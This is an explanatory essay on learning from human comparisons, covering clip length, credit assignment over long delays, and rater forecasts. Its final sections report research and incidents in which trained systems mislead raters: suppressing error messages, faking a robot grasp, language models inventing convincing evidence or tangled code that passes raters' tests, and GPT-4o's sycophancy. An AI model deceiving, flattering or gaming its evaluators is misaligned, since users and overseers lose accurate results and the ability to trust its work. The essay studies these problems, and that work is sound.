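Comparing two clips is less wasteful than approving one, because only the difference between their totals counts. Two nine-month clips that are identical except for the boiler visit still differ by 1 unit, so the rater's answer is as informative as it was for the one-day clips. But real clips would never match so closely. If a building's other costs vary independently by about 1 unit from day to day, the totals of two nine-month clips will typically differ by about 23 units. The rater's choice would then depend almost entirely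 on those other costs, and the learner would need a great many comparisons to detect the cost of a visit.

All of this assumes that raters judge a clip by its total. People often pay little attention to duration when judging experiences. If raters do the same, longer clips won't make their answers predictable in this way, but those answers won't reflect the total either.

Clips don't all have to be the same length. Du and colleagues give the example of a car journey, which a rater could judge in natural units such as crossing a junction or parking. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 results to problems with too many states to list, and lets the software choose the number and length of clips for each run. In its guarantee for thumbs-up feedback, equal lengths do best, because each clip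 adds a penalty that grows exponentially with its length, so lengthening one clip adds more than shortening another removes. With rewards of up to 0.5 per step, the penalties for two 10-step clips total about 300, while those for a 5-step clip and a 15-step clip total about 1,800.

This is weak evidence against cutting clips at natural boundaries. The result concerns a guarantee proved by a standard method, and a sharper analysis might find some advantage in letting clip lengths vary. The theory also assumes that the rater understands every clip equally well, but the main reason to show a complete parking manoeuvre is that half of one is hard to judge.

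### Errors in the rater's forecast

The results so far concern raters who look only at the clip, or who know exactly how good each action is. Most raters will fall in between, adding an imperfect forecast to what they have seen. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, work out what clip length suits them. SP3O is a training method that does without a reward model and adjusts the policy directly from comparisons:

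1. The agent acts under its current policy for a number of runs.
2. The software cuts the runs into clips of $L$ steps and draws pairs at random.
3. Several raters judge each pair. The software converts the share of votes for each clip into a difference in score, using the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse.
4. The software makes the actions in the higher-scoring clip more likely and those in the other clip less likely, by an amount that depends on the difference. It limits how far the policy can move before raters see new clips.

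The score behind the votes is a discounted bootstrapped return, which includes a forecast of what will happen after the clip if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. This is easier to judge than regret because the rater doesn't have to know the best possible behaviour.

If raters' forecasts were perfect, clip length would make no difference on average. Assmus and colleagues prove that comparisons of clips of any length from the agent's current policy, even one-step clips, would then push the policy in the same direction as comparisons of entire futures. In their analysis, the only reason to use longer clips is that raters' forecasts are wrong.

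To see how much this matters, they consider the average score of the agent's clips, counting both the rewards inside a clip and the forecast of what follows. Raters' judgments give an estimate of this average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a clip, and $N$ is the total number of steps that raters see before each change to the policy. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. $\nu$ is the largest possible error in a rater's forecast, and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails.

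The first term grows with clip length because the same $N$ steps make only $N/2L$ pairs, and an average over fewer clips is less reliable. The second term shrinks with length because the forecast begins later, so discounting gives its errors less weight.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that the effective horizon is 100 steps and no total can exceed 100. Let $\delta$ be 0.05, and let forecasts be wrong by up to 20, a fifth of the maximum. The formula then gives these results:

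| Steps shown before each policy change | Clip length with the lowest limit | Limit at that length | Limit with one-step clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 step | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 100,000 | About 230 steps | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| 1,000,000 | About 370 steps | 4.2 | 20.2 |

With one-step clips, extra footage barely helps, because the forecast error stays at 20 however many clips raters see. With little footage, however, longer clips add more error through lower reliability than they remove from the forecast. At around 19,000 steps of total footage, the best clip length jumps from one step to more than 100, because clips of intermediate length have too much of both kinds of error.

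The formula can recommend one-step clips, even though they did badly in a 2017 test. That test compared equal numbers of answers, while the formula compares equal amounts of footage, and the 2017 team also found short clips more helpful per frame. But the formula leaves out the time raters need to make sense of each new scene. Designers pay for that time too, so the formula underestimates the cost of very short clips.

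It also treats each judgment as a number giving the exact difference between two clips. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this overstates the benefit of long clips, because lopsided votes provide little information about the size of a difference. If all 50 raters prefer the same clip, the software can't determine whether it is better by 10 units or by 20.

### What the simulations tested

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, using clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, and compared it with three methods that use whole runs. For each policy change, SP3O used the same amount of footage as two of these methods, and the third used a little over half as much. For the longest runs, at least one SP3O clip length beat all three whole-run methods on every robot. The team adjusted the simulated raters so that the same gap in average reward gave similar odds at every length, which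 kept predictable answers from putting the whole-run methods at a disadvantage.

A second experiment trained a small language model, GPT-J, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while two rival methods compared complete continuations. When the team lengthened the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two more slowly. Toxicity is a favourable case for short clips because a toxic sentence is usually recognisable on its own. The automatic rater scored each sentence by itself, without forecasting what would follow.

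The most direct test of clip length used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in runs of 1,000 steps. The team tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six different amounts of footage, and averaged the results over 4,000 repetitions. The best clip length increased with the amount of footage the raters saw, as the formula predicts.

However, the raters in this test were simulated, and their forecasts were unrealistically good. The program based its forecast for each clip on the rewards the agent went on to collect in that run, as if a rater knew on the first day whether this particular boiler was going to fail. The experiment therefore supports the general trade-off, but it can't show how long clips should be for people who misjudge the future. Under the formula, 68% of any forecast error remains even at 40 steps, the longest length tested.

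The method also needed far more answers than people could supply. Under the paper's settings, the robot experiment used 90,000 steps of footage for each policy change when runs lasted 1,000 steps. Cut into 5-step clips, that footage makes 9,000 pairs. Each pair was judged 50 times and the policy changed 100 times, so the experiment used 45 million answers. In 2017, 700 answers were enough for most robot tasks because a reward model generalised from them. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and they suggest using AI raters.

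Of these results on clip length, only some from 2017 come from people watching clips, and each of those clips lasted a second or two.

### Clips for a horizon of a year

The second term of the formula shows how long clips would have to be if length alone were to deal with bad forecasts. To halve the term, compared with one-step clips, the designer needs $\gamma^{L-1} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives

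$$L - 1 = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\gamma} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-\gamma}$$

The clip must therefore cover about 0.69 of the effective horizon. That is just under 5 seconds for an Atari agent with a 7-second horizon, and about eight months for an agent with a one-year horizon. Cutting the forecast term to a tenth would require a clip of 2.3 horizons, or about two years and four months for the agent with the one-year horizon.

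A designer can avoid this by shortening the agent's horizon only up to a point, because an agent with too short a horizon would neglect the boiler. Skipping the visit loses 5 units on average, nine months from now, while making the visit uses 1 unit today. The visit is therefore worthwhile only if those 5 units keep at least a fifth of their weight after discounting, which requires an effective horizon of at least 5.6 months. With a shorter horizon, the agent should skip the visit even if its reward model is perfect. At 5.6 months, halving the forecast term still takes clips of almost four months.

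The formula gives a worst-case limit on the rater's mistake, so halving the term may not halve the mistake itself. In the boiler example, the mistake stays the same size until the clip is long enough to include the failure. An eight-month clip ends a month before the failure is due, so a rater who believes the risk is 1% when it is 10% undervalues the visit by as much as if the clip had ended on the first day. With a nine-month clip the mistake disappears, because the rater can see whether the boiler failed.

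A single nine-month clip will probably show no failure, though. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, raters would need 29 clips of skipped visits, which would take one agent looking after one building almost 22 years to produce. Using many buildings would be faster, but the designer would have to let their boilers go without servicing, and the first clip would still take nine months.

Assmus and colleagues' proof requires clips from the agent's current policy, but an agent that keeps learning throughout its life will have a different policy by the end of an eight-month clip than it had at the start. The 2017 software had a mild form of this problem. In the Atari games, it trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. With eight-month clips, even the newest answer would partly concern decisions made under a policy that the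 agent had long since replaced.

A rater would also have to watch the clips, and watching two in a row at normal speed would take more than sixteen months without a break. The rater's single answer would apply to everything the agent did in both clips, and the decision to skip the boiler's service would be one action among thousands.

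## Passing credit back to actions taken months earlier

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action caused a later result. For an agent trained on comparisons, it can fail in two places. Within a clip, the comparison records that the rater preferred one week to another, but not which of the seven days made the difference. Across clips, the rater sees a flooded cellar caused by a visit skipped nine months earlier, perhaps in footage that nobody watched. A better reward model can help within a clip, but only the algorithm that trains the agent can link events nine months apart.

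### Dividing credit inside a clip

Suppose the boiler agent takes one step per day and clips last a week. In one clip, the agent cancels the service visit on Wednesday. In the other, it lets the engineer in. A rater who knows the risk prefers the second week by 4 units. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the weekly totals, so the reward model can fit this answer by lowering the first week's Wednesday reward by 4 units, or by lowering the reward for each of its seven days by 0.57. A single answer pushes the model towards the even split, because every day counts equally in the total and so gets the same correction.

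More comparisons usually correct this. Ordinary Mondays appear in many other clips, so their scores recover, while cancelled visits keep their low scores. But this fails when two things always happen together. If the agent cancels a visit in every frosty week and in no other, week-long clips can't show whether the rater dislikes the cancelling or the frost.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much an unlimited number of comparisons could reveal about the reward. They assume that raters judge clips by partial return and make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If such raters compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps and empty clips, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur.

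If they compare only whole lives from the beginning, their answers leave more open. One can pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, as long as all starting states get the same one, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. This is called potential shaping. Over a whole life the additions cancel, apart from a constant. For the boiler, let $\Phi$ be −5 for a neglected boiler and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting:

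| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the visit | 0 | −5 |
| Boiler fails nine months later | −50 | −45 |
| Nine months end without a failure | 0 | +5 |
| Total with a failure | −50 | −50 |
| Total without a failure | 0 | 0 |

Comparisons of whole lives cannot distinguish these two rewards. This does not affect the final decision, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. But the shaped reward puts the expected loss on the day of the mistake, which makes it much easier to learn from. A one-day clip of the skipped visit would distinguish the two, so for raters who judge only what they see, short clips provide information about timing that is missing from clips of whole lives.

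The theorem assumes unlimited answers and exact error rates. Skalse and colleagues also leave open what happens when all clips must fall between a minimum and maximum length, as they do in practice. With a few hundred answers, the reward model can only estimate how to divide the credit, and researchers have tried several ways to improve the estimate.

### Reward models that use the rest of the clip

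The 2017 reward model scored each step from what was visible at that step. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the reward model a memory. At every step it updates a hidden state $h$ from the previous one, and the score depends on that state as well:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

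In one task, an agent must pick up a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the data include only the agent's position. A reward model without memory can't distinguish a visit to the treasure with the key from one without it. Its squared error in predicting a run's total reward was 7.8, against 0.4 to 0.5 for three models with memory. The agent needs the memory too, because agents that received the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly. The researchers therefore gave the agent the reward model's hidden state.

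A caretaker's reward model could use such a memory to track the months since the last service. But in these experiments the memory started blank in each run, and the runs lasted 100 steps in four tasks and 500 in the fifth. A program labelled each run with its total reward, so the experiments didn't test human comparisons.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human answers, though the humans were the researchers themselves. They replace the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one,

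$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The score $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A decisive moment can therefore count for more than the uneventful steps around it. In two sample clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

On the maze tasks, agents trained on these scores reached 49 on a scale where an expert gets 100. Agents reached 20 with a memoryless reward model, 24 with a model that had memory but equal weights, and 59 with the true reward. The gaps were smaller for walking robots and smaller still for robot arms. But the weights are used only to fit the raters' answers. During training the agent receives $\hat r_t$ without its weight, and Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in training to future work. They also found that the two simpler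 models did better on some tasks when a program gave the answers than when people did, which is a reason for caution about Early's results and the many other experiments with simulated raters.

Neither method accounts for luck. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a bet that wins 10% of the time and loses otherwise, and a safe option worth 0. The sampled comparisons happen to contain more winning bets than losing ones. A reward model that adds up rewards for each step gives part of the credit for a win to betting itself, and it scored betting above playing safe in almost half of 500 training runs.

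Their method has three stages:

1. A network learns from a large record without ratings to compress the next few steps after each action into a short code.
2. The reward model learns from raters' comparisons to score each action given the code for what followed it.
3. To train the agent, the software averages each action's score over the futures that the unrated record makes likely.

In the gambling example, the third stage steadily restored the right order because most bets in the record lose. Skipped visits have the same structure with the odds reversed, since nine out of ten end well. Raters would only have to see both endings often enough to judge them, and the unrated record would show how often each occurs. This approach is attractive for rare failures because unrated footage costs little and raters are bad at estimating frequencies they have never observed.

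With human comparisons, the method scored 71 on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, against 14 for the plain sum and 11 for the Preference Transformer. On some other tasks it had little or no lead. Looking further into the future generally helped up to a point, after which results fluctuated and fell, probably because long futures are hard to compress. The method also uses only the future within the clip, so a week-long clip of a skipped visit leaves out any failure that happens months later.

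### Leaving the clip undivided

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid dividing the credit. They point out that the usual method trains a network on clip totals and then asks it for single steps, which the answers never fixed. PAWS learns advantages from comparisons, adds them up to give each clip a score $A$, and trains the agent to imitate the recorded clips. Every action in a clip gets the same weight, proportional to

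$$\exp(A/\lambda)$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the training on the best clips. SP3O, the method for choosing clip lengths described earlier, likewise moves all the actions of a clip together.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time. When the team used the same kinds of network to weight single steps instead, success fell to 67% with one and 63% with the other. The single-step version got sharply worse as clips grew from 1 step to about 16, while PAWS stayed fairly stable. In another test, the team trained the network on 64-step clips but shortened the clips used to update the agent, and success fell from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at 8.

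The recorded behaviour suited this approach because it came from four agents of different skill, so most clips were good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues say that equal weights work less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions, as in the boiler week. PAWS would give the six days without mistakes the same low weight as the cancelled visit. It works well when an agent is generally skilled or unskilled, but poorly for finding a single serious omission in competent work.

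### When short clips are enough

None of these methods can give credit to an action outside the clip. An agent can still learn to service the boiler from clips of a day or a week if four conditions hold. None of the papers lists them, but they follow from Skalse and colleagues' theorem and the ordinary requirements of reinforcement learning.

1. The late result appears in some of the clips.
2. Raters can tell that it is good or bad without knowing its history.
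3. The value of a long period is the sum of the values of its parts.
4. The learner gives enough weight to results that far ahead, and can discover what leads to them.

The boiler example can fail the first condition through bad sampling alone. Suppose one skipped visit in ten leads to a flooded cellar, and each flood lasts two days. A one-day clip drawn at random from the nine months after a skipped visit then has a 1 in 1,350 chance of showing a flood. The software therefore has to search for unusual scenes instead of drawing clips at random.

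A flooded cellar easily meets the second condition, but other results don't. A healthy bank balance at the end of the year looks the same whether the caretaker saved fuel or stopped paying for insurance, so a rater would need to see the history to tell which happened.

The third condition fails when a pattern matters. Tenants may put up with ten cold days spread over a winter but move out after ten in a row. If the reward model scores each cold day by itself, both winters get the same total. A reward model with the kind of memory Early and colleagues use could capture the difference if clips were long enough to show ten days. A designer could also add a count of consecutive cold days to what the agent and the reward model observe, and then even one-day clips would be enough.

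For the fourth condition, suppose an agent knows the true risk and acts once a day. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, it discounts the expected loss of 5 units, 270 steps away, to $5\gamma^{270}$ and compares that with the 1 unit it would give up to make the visit.

| Discount factor per day | Effective horizon | Expected loss as the agent weighs it | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
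| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.33 | Skip |
| 0.994 | 167 days | 0.98 | Skip, by a hair |
| 0.995 | 200 days | 1.29 | Service |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 3.82 | Service |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.994, which corresponds to the minimum horizon of 5.6 months calculated earlier. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 treats a 50-unit loss from a flood nine months away as a loss of 3.3 units.

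The right factor also depends on how often the agent acts. With one step per hour, nine months is 6,480 steps, and the switch happens at a higher factor, about 0.99975. A factor of 0.999 is ample for daily steps but would give the hourly agent a horizon of only six weeks. A designer who copies a factor from another project without checking the length of its steps can accidentally make the agent short-sighted.

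### How a learner traces a loss back

A suitable discount factor makes the failure matter, but the agent still has to learn that skipping the visit raises its chance. Most agents learn this through their value function, and temporal-difference learning is a standard way of training one. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it just received plus its estimate for the new state. It then moves the old estimate part of the way:

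$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ might be 0.1. The bracket measures how much better or worse things turned out than the learner expected.

Suppose the learner keeps a separate estimate for each day since the skipped visit. When the boiler first fails, on day 270, only the estimate for day 269 gets worse. The next time the agent neglects a boiler and reaches day 269, the estimate for day 268 gets worse too. In this simplest version, the effect of the failure moves back one day per neglected boiler, so it takes 270 rounds of nine months, or more than 200 years in one building, to reach the original decision. Even then, the estimate for that decision changes only slightly, because each update moves an estimate just part of the way.

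Practical systems are much faster because they replay stored experience many times, update several steps at once, and use networks that treat one neglected day much like the next. But *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, with a delayed reward, the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its initial errors grows exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

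The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the end and credits every decision with the total that followed it. The first day's decision then gets credit immediately, but that credit also includes the effects of everything else that happened over the nine months. If a building's other costs vary by about 1 unit a day, as in the earlier example, the 4-unit advantage of servicing is small compared with the noise. The learner would need about 190 serviced and 190 neglected boilers before the difference reached two standard errors.

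RUDDER tries to get the immediate credit without so much noise. Its name stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", the return being the total reward of a run. It works in three steps:

1. A network with a memory reads completed runs and learns, at every step, to predict the run's total reward.
2. The software replaces the reward at each step with the change in that prediction.
3. The agent learns from the new rewards, which add up to the same total.

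Suppose the agent has so far booked half its visits. Before the decision, a well-trained network predicts a total of −3, halfway between −1 and −5. Booking the visit raises the prediction to −1 and skipping it lowers it to −5, so the agent immediately gets +2 or −2. Nine months after a skipped visit, the agent gets −45 if the boiler fails and +5 if it doesn't. These average out to zero, so the agent learns nothing more by waiting. The later numbers match the shaped reward in the table above, because both methods move reward between steps of a run without changing its total.

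Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that such a redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged even if the network's predictions are poor. They give the example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. If bad weather delays deliveries and raises the cost, the network can learn to attribute the extra cost to the weather, which makes the repairer's estimate for the brand less noisy. In artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was much faster than Monte Carlo learning and exponentially faster than a common form of temporal-difference learning. It also improved scores on Atari games, most of all in those with delayed rewards.

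However, the network can accurately predict a bad total from a picture of the flooded cellar on the last day, and still assign no blame to the skipped visit. The RUDDER team calls this "explaining away" and has to design its method to work around it. Simpler later methods don't try to find the cause in a single run. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the total evenly among all steps. A 50-unit failure would then reduce the credit for each of 270 days by about 0.19, and the skipped visit would stand out only after many runs in which the other days varied.

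Good redistribution also can't supply evidence that the record lacks. Even if the network removed all the other costs, chance would still decide which neglected boilers failed. The learner would need about 56 neglected boilers before the 4-unit gap reached two standard errors. RUDDER can use those outcomes efficiently, but only after they have occurred.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare outcome supervision, which judges a whole run once at the end, with process supervision, which judges each step. They prove that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically, as long as the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Many researchers had assumed that it needs fundamentally more data. The paper suggests that the gap seen in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms.

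In principle, then, a learner could eventually learn as much about running the boiler from a verdict on the flooded cellar as from one on the skipped visit. But the guarantee covers how much data is needed, not how long it takes to collect. The second result in Jia and colleagues is that a policy's advantages can serve as ideal step-by-step rewards if the learner can check final answers or carry on from any point in a run. Software can return to line three of a maths proof and finish it a hundred times, but nobody can return a real building to the day of the decision and rerun the next winter a hundred times.

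### One life without resets

RUDDER learns from completed runs, and an agent that operates indefinitely never completes one. A designer could divide its operation into windows and treat each as a run. But with nine-month windows, a failure in the tenth month falls into the next window, which doesn't include the skipped visit, so the network would learn that skipping is harmless. Longer windows catch slower failures but delay all learning, and the designer has to choose the length before knowing how long the slowest important failure takes to appear.

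Raters also judge a failure only after the agent has received its reward for that day. When the first cellar floods, the reward model has not been trained on such a scene, so its score is a guess. Suppose it gives 0. A few days later, raters compare the flood with an ordinary day, and from then on the reward model scores floods at −50. If the agent learns from each reward only once, it has already learned from the 0, and the new score won't affect it until the next flood. If it keeps skipping visits, that flood is seven and a half years away on average.

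In a game this hardly matters, because the agent soon loses again and then gets the corrected score. For a long-lived agent, the designer would have to keep the record, assign −50 to the old flood and train the agent on it again. Taranovic and colleagues note that such relabelling is common practice in methods that learn from stored experience. A brain-like AGI that learns from its reward as it goes would not automatically relabel its past experience.

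Correcting the reward also doesn't immediately correct the agent's values. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes illustrates how an agent learns values from reward with MuZero, a game-playing program that would make random moves forever if its reward were always 0. He does not discuss late verdicts from raters, but his account implies that after the reward model is corrected, the agent keeps its existing values until further learning changes them.

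The delay can do harm even when the new reward is ideal. Suppose the raters have learned the true risk, so the reward model now gives −5 as soon as a visit is skipped. The agent still values skipping at 0 and a visit at −1, and each skip moves its estimate for skipping a tenth of the way to −5. The estimate falls to −0.5, then −0.95, then −1.36, so the agent skips three more visits before it changes its behaviour. At one decision every nine months, that takes more than two years and brings a 27% chance of another failure.

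An agent that plans with a model of the world, as Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do, might catch up sooner by thinking through a skipped visit instead of waiting for a real one. That would depend on how well its model predicts boilers and whether its values already reflect how bad a flood is. The designer might look inside the agent to check whether they do. Byrnes doubts this would be practical, because a brain-like AGI might have millions of learned concepts to inspect and would keep changing as it ran. A company that kept pausing its agent for inspection might also lose out to a less careful competitor.

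A single life also gives an agent few chances to learn from a failure, since one building would need almost 22 years of skipped visits to make even one failure nearly certain. An agent that books every visit never sees what happens without one, so it can't discover that a newer boiler no longer needs them. Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here, because its coverage assumption requires a record of both booked and skipped visits.

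Pooling records from a hundred buildings would be faster, but only if the buildings differ in the ways that matter. If one hard winter or one faulty batch of valves causes most of the failures, the learner may gain little more from ten floods than from one.

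## How comparisons come to favour results that show at once

Even a learner that assigns credit perfectly learns only from the raters' comparisons, which tend to favour results that show at once. Clips seldom include harms that appear late, so raters forecast what happens after the clip ends. Training then selects behaviour that makes the forecast more favourable or the clip look better.

### Late costs rarely fall inside a clip

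Suppose the software collects a year of footage from many buildings, cuts each year into 52 weekly clips and draws pairs at random. In buildings where agents skip the boiler visit, one year in ten contains a failure that takes up one week, so about 4 pairs in 1,000 show a failure. In buildings where agents book the visit, every year contains one, so about 38 pairs in 1,000 show the engineer and the bill. Raters therefore see the expense of a visit about ten times as often as they see a failure that follows from skipping it.

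With unlimited answers this wouldn't matter, because the reward model could learn that a failure is 50 times as bad as a visit. But Christiano and colleagues used only 700 comparisons for a robot task. Among 700 pairs from neglected buildings, about 3 would show a failure, and there is a 7% chance that none would. The rater would reject the clip of the flooded cellar each time, but three answers barely distinguish a penalty of 5 units from one of 50. Servicing yields more total reward than neglect only if the learned penalty exceeds 10.

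The problem is more extreme for chat assistants, because their raters compare single replies. If a reply has a consequence the following week, the comparison can reflect only the rater's prediction of it.

### What training does with a forecast

A rater who doesn't see the outcome has to guess it from the clip, so anything in the clip that changes the guess also changes the reward.

Suppose the rater thinks that skipping a visit carries a 4% risk of failure. This estimate is too low, but it is above the 2% at which servicing is worthwhile, so the rater still tends to prefer the visit. Then, while trying things out, the agent happens to clean the rust off a neglected boiler. The cleaning costs 0.1 units and does nothing for the valves, but it makes the boiler look sound, so the rater now puts the risk at 0.5%.

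| Behaviour | True average total | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Book the visit | −1 | −1 |
| Skip the visit | −5 | −2 |
| Skip the visit and clean off the rust | −5.1 | −0.35 |

The rater picks the cleaned boiler over the serviced one 66% of the time, so training makes cleaning more common, even if the agent has no intention of fooling anybody. If the reward model also scored the flood below −6.5, booking the visit would still earn the agent more reward, but the reward model may not learn that score from a handful of failures in the clips.

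Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically for raters who see only part of what happens. Write $\vec s$ for everything that happens in a run, $G(\vec s)$ for its true total reward and $\vec o$ for what the rater sees. After seeing $\vec o$, the rater gives each possible run a probability $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ and judges by the expected total:

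$$G_{\mathrm{obs}} = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

An ordinary learner is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it maximises the average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, which measures how good the runs look, instead of the average of $G$. The theory is about hidden events, but it can also cover short clips if we treat each clip as a long run whose later steps appear blank to the rater.

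Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the agent's results by more, on average, than under the best policy, and the agent's behaviour looks better than the best policy does.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent's results by less than under the best policy, but the agent earns less true reward.

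They prove that at least one of these must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

The cleaned boiler is a case of deceptive inflation. A plain skipped visit is also a case if the rater believes the risk is 1%, because the definition doesn't require the agent to hide anything.

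Overjustification comes from raters who are too suspicious. Suppose an engineer serviced the boiler just before the clip begins, but the rater thinks there is an even chance that nobody did. The rater then counts a quiet week as an expected loss of 2.5 units. A second visit loses 1 unit but removes the doubt, so the agent learns to call out an engineer the boiler doesn't need. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

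They also simulated an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. When the simulated rater was too trusting about missing messages, the agent learned to suppress error messages. When the rater was too suspicious of missing messages, the agent produced long logs that the rater didn't want.

A learner that has the rater's beliefs as input can correct for some of this. In four tests, such a learner found the best policy three times, while the ordinary learner never did. In the remaining test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the rater's answers could determine only an average value for the two cases, and more comparisons wouldn't have separated them. The program in these tests had the simulated rater's exact beliefs, but designers rarely know what their raters believe.

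### Approval that rises without better results

The same selection occurred in 2017, when OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand on human comparisons. The hand learned only to appear to grasp an object, because raters approved an apparent grip as readily as a real one. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the rater's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in language models. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and gave arguments for its answer. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and compared the raters' verdicts with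 the correct answers before and after the model's reinforcement learning.

For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
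|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The models had learned to invent or select evidence more convincingly, and to write tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed the full set. The raters put in as much effort as before.

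In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They describe their evidence as partial, but consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the original paper's conclusions.

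The numbers are therefore a doubtful guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. Even if they are accurate, they concern errors that a rater with more time could have found on the same day, and extra time that day would not let a rater see how a boiler performs next winter.

A better-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in late April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

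OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the affair, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

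This is good evidence that a company can mistake immediate approval for improvement, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

### First impressions and effects weeks later

Two recent experiments compared people's immediate ratings of an AI with what happened over several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and told users about themselves, while the least relationship-seeking were cold and formal.

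After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the others more so. A month of talking to the relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health, but it increased people's wish for future AI companionship.

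Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. However, the more engaging versions' lead shrank over the month without reversing, so a comparison after the first day would still have picked them but exaggerated the difference. The choice would be wrong only if judged by something other than how engaging the chatbot is.

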